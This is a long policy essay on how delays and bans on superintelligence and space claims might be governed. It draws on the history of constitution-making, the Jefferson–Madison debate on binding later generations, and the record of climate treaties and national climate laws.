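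Goldstein and Salib ask what is new about Ord's long reflection, since liberal societies have debated their values for centuries. Ord could agree and reply that the aim is to avoid cutting that debate short. They would then disagree only about a few bans. Instead of these, Goldstein and Salib would distribute property in space and let markets reallocate it.

Humanity would lose little at first by delaying interstellar settlement. Ord has calculated that it could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve. A ban on using resources elsewhere in the solar system would become a serious constraint much sooner. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years. Delaying superintelligence could be harmful from the start, because people would forgo cures and wealth, and every government would worry that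 a rival was cheating.

A narrow ban must also work every time. One government could break a ban on interstellar probes with a single launch, and nobody could catch a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light.

### Who could order a delay

Ord's reflection may need no formal structure, but the ban on irreversible steps that protects it does, because someone has to decide which steps count as irreversible, punish those who take them anyway, and say when the delay is over. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that making the world safe already requires some of the decisions that the reflection is supposed to settle.

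Some questions can't wait. If an AI system can suffer, a legislature that postpones the question of protecting it leaves it without legal protection. A temporary ban on cruelty would be easy to reverse if the systems turned out to feel nothing. Postponing a decision about who owns space favours whoever gets there first, unless a ban on claiming territory holds in the meantime.

Elected governments could impose much of the delay on their own. Congress can legitimately forbid American companies to claim space, though it can't divide up space for everyone. It wouldn't need other countries' permission for such a ban, because Americans would be limiting their own companies' freedom. A rival country could still go ahead, so a lasting ban would need a treaty among at least the countries able to launch large spacecraft or build the most advanced AI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids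 countries to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies, though Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources the treaty forbids.

Citizens' assemblies could help choose what to delay and judge at each deadline whether the reasons for delay still held, but they couldn't stop a launch. Markets couldn't either, and first-come property rights would end the delay on space at once. AI systems could watch for violations, but giving a machine the power to enforce the ban forever would itself be irreversible.

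A treaty would therefore need a rule for lifting the ban as well as one for imposing it. If lifting it required every member's consent, one government could keep it in place indefinitely, as Hanson fears. If the strongest member could lift it alone, the ban would last only until that member was ready to launch. Letting two-thirds of member countries lift the ban, in votes held on fixed dates, would avoid both problems, provided the strongest member had to respect the result.

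## Whether new constitutions win consent and last: the record

A treaty that set voting rules for lifting a ban on claims in space would be a kind of constitution, since it would govern how people made later decisions. Countries have written constitutions for more than two centuries, so there is some evidence on whether a special body can write basic rules that people accept and later generations keep.

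Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, counted national referendums between 1789 and 2016 and found that voters approved 168 of 179 new constitutions, or 94%. But dictators called many of these votes, and some would not have accepted defeat. Uruguay's military government, for example, lost its referendum in 1980 and put parts of its plan into effect anyway. Cases in which people could refuse a new constitution are therefore better evidence of whether constitutions win consent.

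### Philadelphia, 1787

The legislatures of 12 of the 13 American states sent delegates to Philadelphia in 1787. Congress had asked them only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and any amendment needed the consent of every state. The 55 men who attended met behind closed doors and wrote a new constitution instead. They also replaced the unanimity rule. The constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that did, and a specially elected convention would decide for each state.

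Nine states ratified the US Constitution within about nine months of its signing, though some of the votes were close. Massachusetts approved it by 187 to 168, after supporters agreed to recommend amendments. Rhode Island had refused to send delegates to the convention that drafted it, and its voters rejected the text by more than ten to one in a referendum that supporters boycotted. The state ratified in 1790, by two votes, after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Because the Constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, no single state could block the others, but the states that had joined could put pressure on the rest. Enslaved people could not vote on ratification in any state, and almost no women could.

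The delegates protected two bargains from amendment. One prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed, but by then South Carolina had reopened its trade and imported about 40,000 people. The other bargain, which has no end date, guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to give it up. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790. By 2020 California had about 69 times as many as Wyoming, and each still had two senators.

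Some states might have stayed out without these promises. That is a reason to make concessions, but not to make them permanent. The slave trade clause had an end date, which let a later majority end that bargain, whereas the Senate rule gives the states that benefit from it a permanent veto over changing it. The people who suffered most from the slave trade had no part in the bargain.

### Iceland, 2010 to 2013

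Iceland's process was far more open. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, parliament decided to convene a constituent assembly. Ólafsson (2025) recounts in *Constitutional Reform Revisited* that almost 1,000 randomly chosen citizens first met to name the values a new constitution should express. Voters then elected 25 members from 522 candidates. The Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, including ballots that might have been traceable to voters, so parliament appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council instead. One declined, and the candidate in 26th place took the seat.

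The Council published its minutes, broadcast weekly sessions and invited suggestions from the public, according to the University of Iceland's *The Constitutional Council (2011)*. It finished in four months, and all its members supported the draft. In October 2012 an advisory referendum asked whether the draft should form the basis of a new constitution. The National Electoral Commission's *Outcome of the counting of votes cast in the referendum* (2012) records 73,408 votes in favour, or 67% of those who answered, and 36,252 against. Turnout was 49%, and about 31% of all registered voters supported the draft.

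Parliament never voted on the draft constitution. In early 2013 three party leaders postponed the matter and proposed an easier way to amend the constitution during the next parliamentary term. Any change made that way would still have needed support from 40% of the electorate, more than the draft had received. The government then lost its majority, and its successor had no interest in the draft.

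*Chain of Legitimacy*, a paper by the Council member Thorvaldur Gylfason, argues that a parliament undermines its own legitimacy if it ignores a constitutional referendum, even an advisory one. Others blame the fishing industry, because the draft made natural resources public property. Ólafsson thinks the Council was also at fault. It avoided contact with parliament while it worked and saw itself as speaking directly for the nation. Some members later insisted that parliament pass the text almost unchanged. Parliament had given the Council only vague instructions and had no plan for a finished draft.

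Gylfason is right that the referendum gave parliament a strong reason to debate the draft and vote on it. But the referendum question was about a "basis" for a new constitution, so the result didn't oblige parliament to adopt every word. Smaller packages of amendments failed in 2016 and 2021. Ólafsson concludes that campaigners for the 2011 draft are too few to revive it but strong enough to block the alternatives. Iceland still uses its 1944 constitution, which people at the time generally expected to be provisional.

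### Chile, 2019 to 2023

Chile's politicians did settle in advance what would happen to a draft. After violent protests in 2019, party leaders agreed on how to replace the 1980 constitution, written under General Pinochet's dictatorship. In a referendum the next year, 78% of voters wanted a new one. An elected convention would write it, each article would need the votes of two thirds of the members, and a binding referendum would follow.

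Larrain, Negretto and Voigt (2023), in *How not to write a constitution*, trace the failure partly to how the convention was elected. The convention had 155 members, with equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats reserved for indigenous peoples. Independents could run on their own lists, and 104 of the members belonged to no party. Right-wing parties won 37 seats, short of the 52 they needed to block an article, so the two-thirds rule didn't force the left to compromise with them. Six months later, the right won 44% of the seats in the lower house of Congress.

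The convention also had to win over many people who had not voted in the election for its members. Voting in that election was voluntary, and 41.5% of the electorate took part. Voting in the final referendum was compulsory, and turnout was about 86%, so at least half of those who voted on the draft had not helped to choose the people who wrote it.

The convention's procedures made matters worse. Its committees could pass proposals by a simple majority, so radical ideas became public even when they had no chance of passing in the full convention. Each committee wrote its own part, and members never debated a single complete draft. Support for the new constitution fell from 56% in January 2022 to 35% in May. The final text had 388 articles and included a right to abortion and separate legal systems for indigenous peoples. In September voters rejected it by 62% to 38%.

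For the next attempt, Congress appointed experts to prepare a text, and an elected council revised it. This time right-wing parties won about two thirds of the council's seats, more than the three fifths needed to change the text. Voters rejected the result too, by 55.76% to 44.24%, according to Decide Chile's *Informe Plebiscito Constitucional 2023* (2024). The legal scholar Couso (2024) concludes that a country's polarization continues while it writes a constitution.

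An old constitution can survive such votes even if everyone wants a new one. Suppose 40 voters want a left-wing text, 40 want a right-wing one and 20 want a moderate one. The left and right each prefer the existing constitution to the other's draft, and the moderates prefer it to both. The existing constitution then beats either draft by 60 to 40. Opinion in Chile was messier, but this may help explain why voters kept a constitution written in secret for a dictatorship over two drafts by elected bodies. By then, democratic governments had also removed most of its authoritarian features.

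President José Antonio Kast, whose party led the second council, has since returned to the ordinary method of amending the constitution through Congress. In August, Ojeda (2026) reported in *Reforma de seguridad* that Kast would seek changes on security and hoped to have them passed before Christmas.

### Ireland and British Columbia

In *Lessons From Chile*, Gardels argues that ordinary citizens should write constitutions, rather than elected delegates. Ireland has the most experience with anything similar, although its assemblies have dealt with particular clauses rather than a whole constitution. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. Later assemblies had 99 citizens and a chair. These bodies could only recommend changes. To amend the constitution, the government and parliament had to put a recommendation to a binding referendum.

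| Change put to Irish voters | Year | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 2015 | 62% |
| Lower the minimum age for the president from 35 to 21 | 2015 | 27% |
| Let parliament legalize abortion more widely | 2018 | 66% |
| Recognize families not based on marriage | 2024 | 32% |
| Replace a clause on mothers' duties in the home with one on family care | 2024 | 26% |

The Constitutional Convention had recommended both of the changes on the ballot in 2015. Voters approved same-sex marriage, which 79% of the convention's members had backed, but rejected a lower age for the president, which only about half had wanted. The size of the majority in an assembly may therefore help predict how the public will vote.

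Abortion in Ireland is the strongest case for citizens' assemblies, because politicians had avoided the subject for years. Members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and recommended a more liberal law than many politicians expected. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals before the referendum. Many voters had probably changed their minds long before the assembly met, so it may have done more to persuade politicians than to persuade the public.

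The defeats in 2024 are harder to interpret. An assembly had recommended obliging the state to support care. The government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and some carers and disabled people opposed it for that reason. Voters rejected the amendment, but nobody knows whether they would have approved the assembly's proposal.

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, 160 citizens chosen by lot spent much of 2004 studying how the province elected its legislature. They voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters agreed, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but the proposal failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%. In the election held the same day, the governing party kept its majority in the legislature with 46% of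 the vote.

A high threshold can guard against short-lived enthusiasm, and support for the same system fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. But politicians elected under the old system had set the threshold for replacing it. An assembly on AI would face the same problem if the governments and companies whose power it might reduce could set the threshold for its proposals.

### Whether participation improves the result

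Cross-country studies disagree about the value of involving the public in making a constitution. In *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi examined 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. Countries tended to become more democratic afterwards if citizens had helped make the constitution. Taking part in the drafting mattered much more than voting in a referendum at the end.

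By contrast, Gabriel Negretto concluded in *Constitution-making and Liberal Democracy* (2020) that checks on government and protections for rights improved when several elected parties had cooperated on the text, but that direct participation by citizens made no clear difference. Alexander Hudson compared Brazil, South Africa and Iceland in *The Veil of Participation* (2021) and found that suggestions from the public had little effect on the text where political parties were strong.

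None of these studies can easily separate the effects of participation from the effects of its causes. A government that invites the public to help write a constitution may already be more willing to share power, and its country might have become more democratic anyway. Chile fits Negretto's account well, since both of its drafts came from bodies in which one side could ignore the other. Iceland fits less well, since its Council agreed unanimously but did not include the parties whose votes it needed.

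### How long constitutions last

About half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, it would be about 3.6%. Roughly one constitution in 40 would then last a century, and practically none would last a millennium. The real record is similar. By 2014, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted a century, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

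Wars and other crises make replacement more likely. In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins and colleagues identify ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat. They also find that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easy to amend, if they are detailed and if many groups take part in making and maintaining them. Groups that have bargained over the details have more to lose if someone replaces the text.

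Norway's constitution of 1814 illustrates the value of easy amendment. Members of one parliament propose a change, and the next parliament votes on it after an election, so voters get a chance to object. A determined majority can still change the constitution within a few years. Ginsburg and Melton think this flexibility let a document from a very different era survive.

The US constitution has lasted even longer without any of the three features. A small group wrote it, it is short, and it is very hard to amend. Three quarters of the states have to approve a change, so 13 states with as little as 4% of the population can block one. Judges have reinterpreted the text, which may have made up for some of this rigidity. The constitution did not prevent a civil war over slavery, an issue its drafters had postponed.

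How long a constitution lasts is, on its own, a poor measure of its success. It can last because people value it, because its opponents can't agree on a replacement, or because the people who benefit from it can veto change. If machines enforced a constitution, a good one would be much safer, but people would lose the ways they have escaped bad ones.

### Jefferson and Madison

Jefferson proposed that all laws and constitutions expire after 19 years, which happens to match how long constitutions typically last. He reached that proposal through a moral argument in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. The argument starts from the premise that the living hold the earth "in usufruct", meaning they may use it but not use it up. A person can't bind land after death, because it no longer belongs to them. A whole generation can't either, because its rights are only the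 sum of its members' rights. Jefferson concludes that one generation has no more authority over the next than one independent nation has over another.

Jefferson used French mortality tables to calculate how long a constitution, law or public debt could rightfully last. He thought a majority's decision lost its authority once half the adults alive when it was made had died, and that anything that lasted longer would rest on force rather than right.

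He also answered the objection that later generations can repeal whatever they dislike. Repeal would be enough only if majorities could always get their way, he wrote, and they can't, because representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery corrupts them. An expiry date instead requires people who want to keep a law to win a vote.

Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that a constitution that people often rewrote would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each deadline would encourage new factions. If people failed to agree in time, there might be no government at all. Renewing a good law would face the same obstacles as repealing a bad one. Property would also lose value as the deadline approached, since nobody could be sure that the laws protecting it would continue.

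Madison also disagreed about debts. The living inherit roads, buildings and other improvements, and can fairly be asked to pay for them. A debt taken on to repel an invasion may benefit people not yet born more than those who borrowed the money. He thought it was enough for each generation to pass on benefits at least as large as the burdens.

His deepest objection was that if only express consent counted, every person who came of age would have to approve every law, including the rule that majorities may decide. He therefore accepted tacit consent, which we may assume if people do not object. He admitted that this doctrine could be dangerous, but thought wise institutions could reduce the danger more easily than they could cope with laws that kept expiring.

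Madison has the better argument about ordinary law and debt, but events in Iceland and British Columbia support Jefferson's doubts about repeal. Most people who voted in each place wanted a change, yet the old rules stayed. Silence is also poor evidence of consent when objecting is useless or dangerous, as it was for enslaved people in Madison's state.

Fourteen American states must ask their voters every 10 to 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. Legislators can't prevent the vote, and the old text stays in force if voters say no, so there is no gap in government. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists a 74% yes vote in Hawaii in 1976 and a 77% no vote in Michigan in 1978. No such vote has led to a convention since Rhode Island's in 1984. Voters may be content, or they may fear what a convention would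 do.

Jefferson's formula would work badly in a society with very long lives or digital minds. If nobody aged, half the adults might take thousands of years to die, and the first constitution would remain valid until then. If the population doubled every year, newcomers would make up half of it within a year, but the constitution would still be valid because hardly any of the original voters would have died. A better rule would require a review once people who had never voted on the constitution became a majority. It would also need to limit new digital voters, or a government could trigger a review whenever it liked by creating more of them.

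### Who should write the rules

Ireland changed its constitution after using assemblies chosen by lot, while Chile failed twice with elected conventions, but the different outcomes may reflect the bodies' very different tasks rather than how their members were chosen. Irish governments asked about one subject at a time and could drop any recommendation before it reached the voters. Chile's first convention had to rewrite the whole constitution within a year of its opening, after a national crisis. If the two countries had exchanged methods, Ireland might have legalized same-sex marriage just as easily through an elected convention, and a Chilean assembly chosen by lot might also have produced an unpopular text.

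Narrow questions may be no easier to pass than whole constitutions. Elkins and Hudson found that voters approved 61% of constitutional amendments, compared with 94% of whole constitutions. Much of the difference is probably due to where the votes took place. Amendments are common in stable democracies such as Switzerland and Australia, where voters often say no, while many new constitutions come from governments that control the result.

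Unlike the special bodies, legislatures can usually turn a proposal into law. They are least trustworthy on rules that affect their own members' power, as in British Columbia. The cases give some support to a division of labour in which a legislature commits in advance to holding a binding vote, a citizens' assembly studies the questions politicians would rather avoid, and the major parties have enough influence over the final text to defend it afterwards. Ireland came close to this in 2018. No international body could copy it directly, because the world has no legislature to make the commitment and no electorate to vote.

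A fair test would give the same task to different kinds of body. Hundreds of towns that wanted to revise their charters could agree to use the same referendum rules and let a lottery decide whether a citizens' assembly, an elected convention or the town council wrote each new charter. If the true pass rates were 65% for assemblies' charters and 50% for councils', researchers would need about 170 towns of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This section covers fewer than ten national cases.

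The researchers should count drafts that never reached a vote as well as those that lost. They could show voters elsewhere the same charter with different descriptions of who wrote it, to learn whether people were judging the text or its authors. After 20 years they could check which charters survived, whether residents who had voted no now accepted them, and whether newcomers found them easy to change.

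## Whether promises bind later governments: the climate record

A constitution mostly sets out how later governments make decisions. A limit on AI development or a ban on claiming asteroids would require more, because later governments would have to keep making sacrifices for a goal that somebody else chose. Climate policy provides some of the best evidence on whether governments do this, since cutting emissions costs money now and most of the benefit comes decades later. States have tried three kinds of environmental treaty since 1987, and some have also tried to bind themselves through their own laws and courts.

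### A promise that is best to break

Governments neglect the future partly because voters do, but even a patient government that never lost an election could have trouble keeping its promises. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best plan available today can stop being the best once other people have acted on it, a problem called time inconsistency.

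Suppose a government wants a steelmaker to replace a dirty furnace with a clean one. The clean furnace costs $100 million to build and no more to run than the old one. The government promises a carbon tax that would cost the company $120 million if it kept the old furnace. The cleaner air is worth $150 million to the public, while the tax costs households $30 million in higher prices for other things. If the company builds the clean furnace and the government keeps the tax, the public is $120 million better off. But once the clean furnace is running, repealing the tax would save households $30 million without losing the cleaner air. The company expects this repeal before it builds, so it keeps the old furnace and the public gets no cleaner air.

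The government would do better if it could not go back on its promise. The company should build only if it thinks the tax has more than an 83% chance of surviving, so a little doubt is enough to stop the company from building. But once it has built, it has a reason to defend the tax, because the tax burdens competitors that still run dirty furnaces. A promise that survives its first few years may therefore become easier to keep.

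Separately, a new government that never shared the goal may break the promise even if its predecessor would have kept it.

### Montreal, 1987

The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and developing countries got ten more years. Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing more trade as others joined.

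The Montreal Protocol was designed to make its limits easy to tighten. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can then tighten the timetable for gases the treaty already covers, without each country ratifying the change. In 1990 members agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

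Members have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

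Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Factories are still allowed to use some of these gases as raw materials for other chemicals, and more gas leaks out than expected. These leaks and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

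It helped that few companies made CFCs, and that DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, expected to sell the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US government estimated the treaty would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them almost $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if every other country had refused to act, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion by cutting its own use. Later presidents therefore had little reason to break the promise, and the trade penalties may deserve less credit than they usually get.

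### Kyoto, 1997

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets. Sunstein quotes an estimate that the treaty would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The United States never sought to ratify it, partly because it set no targets for developing countries whose emissions were growing, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*.

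Kyoto's targets were legally binding, and a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But countries still had to negotiate the next period's targets, and they could refuse to accept any. Canada had promised a 6% cut and was far above its target when it gave notice in 2011 that it would leave. Its government said complying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of emission credits. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took on no new targets. The amendment that set targets for 2013–2020 came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

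All 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied, although nine of them needed emissions credits from abroad. But much of the reduction in their emissions came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which had begun before countries negotiated the treaty. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, or about 50% in total. Kyoto may have slowed the growth a little, but it covered too few countries to stop it.

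### Paris, 2015

Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement because it requires less of each. Members share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each writes its own pledge and is supposed to make it more ambitious every five years. Governments must submit pledges and report their progress, but the treaty doesn't oblige them to meet their pledges, and its compliance committee can't punish them.

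Global emissions have grown more slowly since then, by about 0.8% a year. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest report on the "emissions gap" between pledges and goals. The report's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives these figures:

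| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Warming will now exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. Even the 1.5°C path in the table peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

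If governments keep their pledges, the world will warm by about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the projection was 3–3.5°C. Some of this improvement would have happened without the agreement, because solar and wind power spread faster than even optimists had forecast. Changes in method also account for 0.1°C of the fall between the 2024 and 2025 projections, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

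Montreal and Paris both have regular reviews, but a Montreal review can lead to a vote that changes everyone's obligations, while a Paris review leads only to a request. Climate conferences also work by consensus, which can produce little, as it did at the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the closing "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the collapse and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on money.

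The conference still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But delegates could not agree on guidance for the national pledges that the whole treaty depends on. Separately, about 80 countries signed up to a goal for electricity to supply 35% of the energy the world's consumers use by 2035.

### The United States leaves and returns

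The United States was the first industrial country to ratify the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty that underlies the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved it without opposition. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left on 4 November 2020 and returned on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. It left again on 27 January 2026.

A month later the United States gave notice that it would leave the convention as well. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States remains a member until then, but it sent no delegation to Antalya, for the second year in a row. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

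Returning would be easy, since the treaties' rules would let a new president rejoin the convention in 90 days and the Paris Agreement 30 days later. Just Security argues that the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that some negotiators are already anticipating a possible return after the 2028 election. But if one president can rejoin without a new vote in Congress, the next can leave the same way, so a company planning a power station that will run for forty years can't rely on either decision.

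Anne Olhoff, who directs the UN team's research centre, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. No other country has yet followed the United States out of the convention, so the treaties have kept their members fairly well. But Paris lets each country decide how much to do, so staying in it requires very little of a government.

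### Britain's carbon budgets

A national law can bind a government more tightly than a treaty that carries no penalties. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to 3, originally required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019, which means removals must balance any remaining emissions.

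The Act divides this distant goal into five-year carbon budgets, each a limit on total emissions. Governments set the budgets about 12 years ahead, so most ministers who agree to one will have left office before it begins. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. A government that rejects a recommendation has to explain why. It must also get the committee's advice before loosening a budget, and may loosen one only if circumstances have changed significantly. These rules have made a difference at least once. The Treasury pressed for a review of the budget for 2023–2027, but in 2014 the government left it unchanged, as the committee had advised.

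Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran to 2022. By 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level, and its last coal power station had closed. Not all of this was due to the Act. Emissions were already about a fifth below the 1990 level when Parliament passed it, the recession that followed made the first budget easier to meet, and Britain belonged to the European carbon market for much of the period.

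The Act's main weakness is that any later Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal it if her party won the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, brought a motion for repeal in September 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*), though such motions rarely lead to a law. *Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) reports that voters now care more about the cost of living. The Act has survived changes of government because the main parties agreed with it. If a party that wants repeal wins a majority, the Act's procedures will slow it down only slightly.

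### Courts

Judges have sometimes made reluctant governments keep their climate promises. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, because doing less would breach citizens' human rights. The country narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. The English High Court twice ruled the UK government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones.

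In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court directly addressed the interests of the young, holding that the country's climate law left so much of the emissions cutting until after 2030 that it would later force drastic limits on people's freedom. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and brought forward climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. But parliament still controlled enforcement, and in 2024 it loosened the rules that had made individual ministries correct missed targets.

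Governments are freer to resist international courts than domestic ones. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the rights of older women by doing too little about climate change. The Swiss parliament declared in response that the country was already doing enough.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous opinion in July 2025 after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. It said that countries' Paris pledges must reflect their highest possible ambition. It also found that customary law obliges every state, whether or not it has joined a treaty, to take care not to cause serious harm to the climate. A state that breaches its duties may owe compensation, the court said.

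On this view, the United States will still have climate duties after it leaves the convention. But the opinion is only advisory, and the United States stopped accepting the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s. Lawyers in other countries can use the opinion in their own courts. It will probably have the most effect there, because governments usually obey orders from their own courts.

### The French citizens' convention

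France made a different kind of promise, to adopt what a group of ordinary people decided. In late 2018 a planned fuel tax rise set off the "yellow vest" protests, and the government abandoned the increase. President Emmanuel Macron then announced a citizens' convention on climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot from people reached at random telephone numbers, had to find ways to cut French emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that their proposals would go "unfiltered" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

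The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. They divided into groups on housing, transport, food, consumption and work, and questioned experts. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text. They adopted 149 proposals and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. They asked for referendums only on two changes to the constitution and on a new crime of "ecocide", or severe destruction of the environment. Nearly everything else would go through parliament or the ministries.

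A week later Macron accepted all but three of the proposals. He turned down a 4% tax on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the constitution's preamble. Ministries and parliament then weakened many of the rest. The convention's members had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. The law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice affected three routes. The proposed crime of ecocide became a lesser offence. Macron had agreed to a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so the referendum never took place.

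The dispute over how much France adopted is largely about proposals it acted on only in part, such as the one on flights. Ministers counted these as taken up, so they could claim most of the list. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in early 2021 that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals as written, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. The members met again that February and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

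Macron's promise closely fits the pattern of time inconsistency. The promise was useful to him in the spring of 2019, when he needed to calm the protests and persuade people to give up their weekends. By the time the proposals arrived, he had already achieved both, and keeping his word would have meant fighting industry and parliament. In December 2020 he said that the members' text was not "the Bible or the Koran".

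He had a reasonable point, since Lafont's objection to assemblies applies to 150 people who would rewrite a country's transport, housing and tax laws. Parliament had good reason to examine the proposals, but Macron should have said at the start that it would. A more modest promise, to hold a vote on each proposal by a fixed date and publish reasons for every rejection, would have been easier to keep and check.

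### What carries over to AI and space

The commitments that lasted best were ones that later governments had their own reasons to keep. The economic benefits of the Montreal Protocol far exceeded its costs, and companies that had invested in substitutes had no wish to return to CFCs. Britain's Climate Change Act gave ministers a near deadline instead of a distant one, and a committee that could embarrass them if they missed it. Courts held governments to their commitments where governments were already used to obeying court rulings. Legal force alone did much less. Canada, for example, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol even though it was binding.

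A threat to withhold chips and chipmaking machines could work much like Montreal's trade penalties, as long as the leading country still needed foreign suppliers. But DuPont could sell another gas, while AI has no obvious substitute, so a company that gave up superintelligence might have nothing nearly as valuable to sell.

Climate treaties can also survive substantial cheating. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, which is harmful, but every later cut would still be worth making. A ban on superintelligence, like one on interstellar probes, could fail after a single violation. Scientists in other countries could detect the Chinese CFCs in the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Rocket launches are much easier to see, so a promise about space would be easier to verify.

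A ban on claims in space might be no harder to abandon than the Paris Agreement, since the Outer Space Treaty also lets a country leave with one year's notice. Climate rules have defenders such as the owners of clean furnaces, but a space ban would lack them because nobody makes money from an asteroid that everyone leaves alone. Private claims would quickly create such defenders, which is a reason to expect an early grant of property to outlast an early ban. Governments could try to correct this by promising every country a share of future income from space if it keeps the ban until the agreed date. That promise would also need protection, perhaps from a fund that the spacefaring countries paid into at the start.

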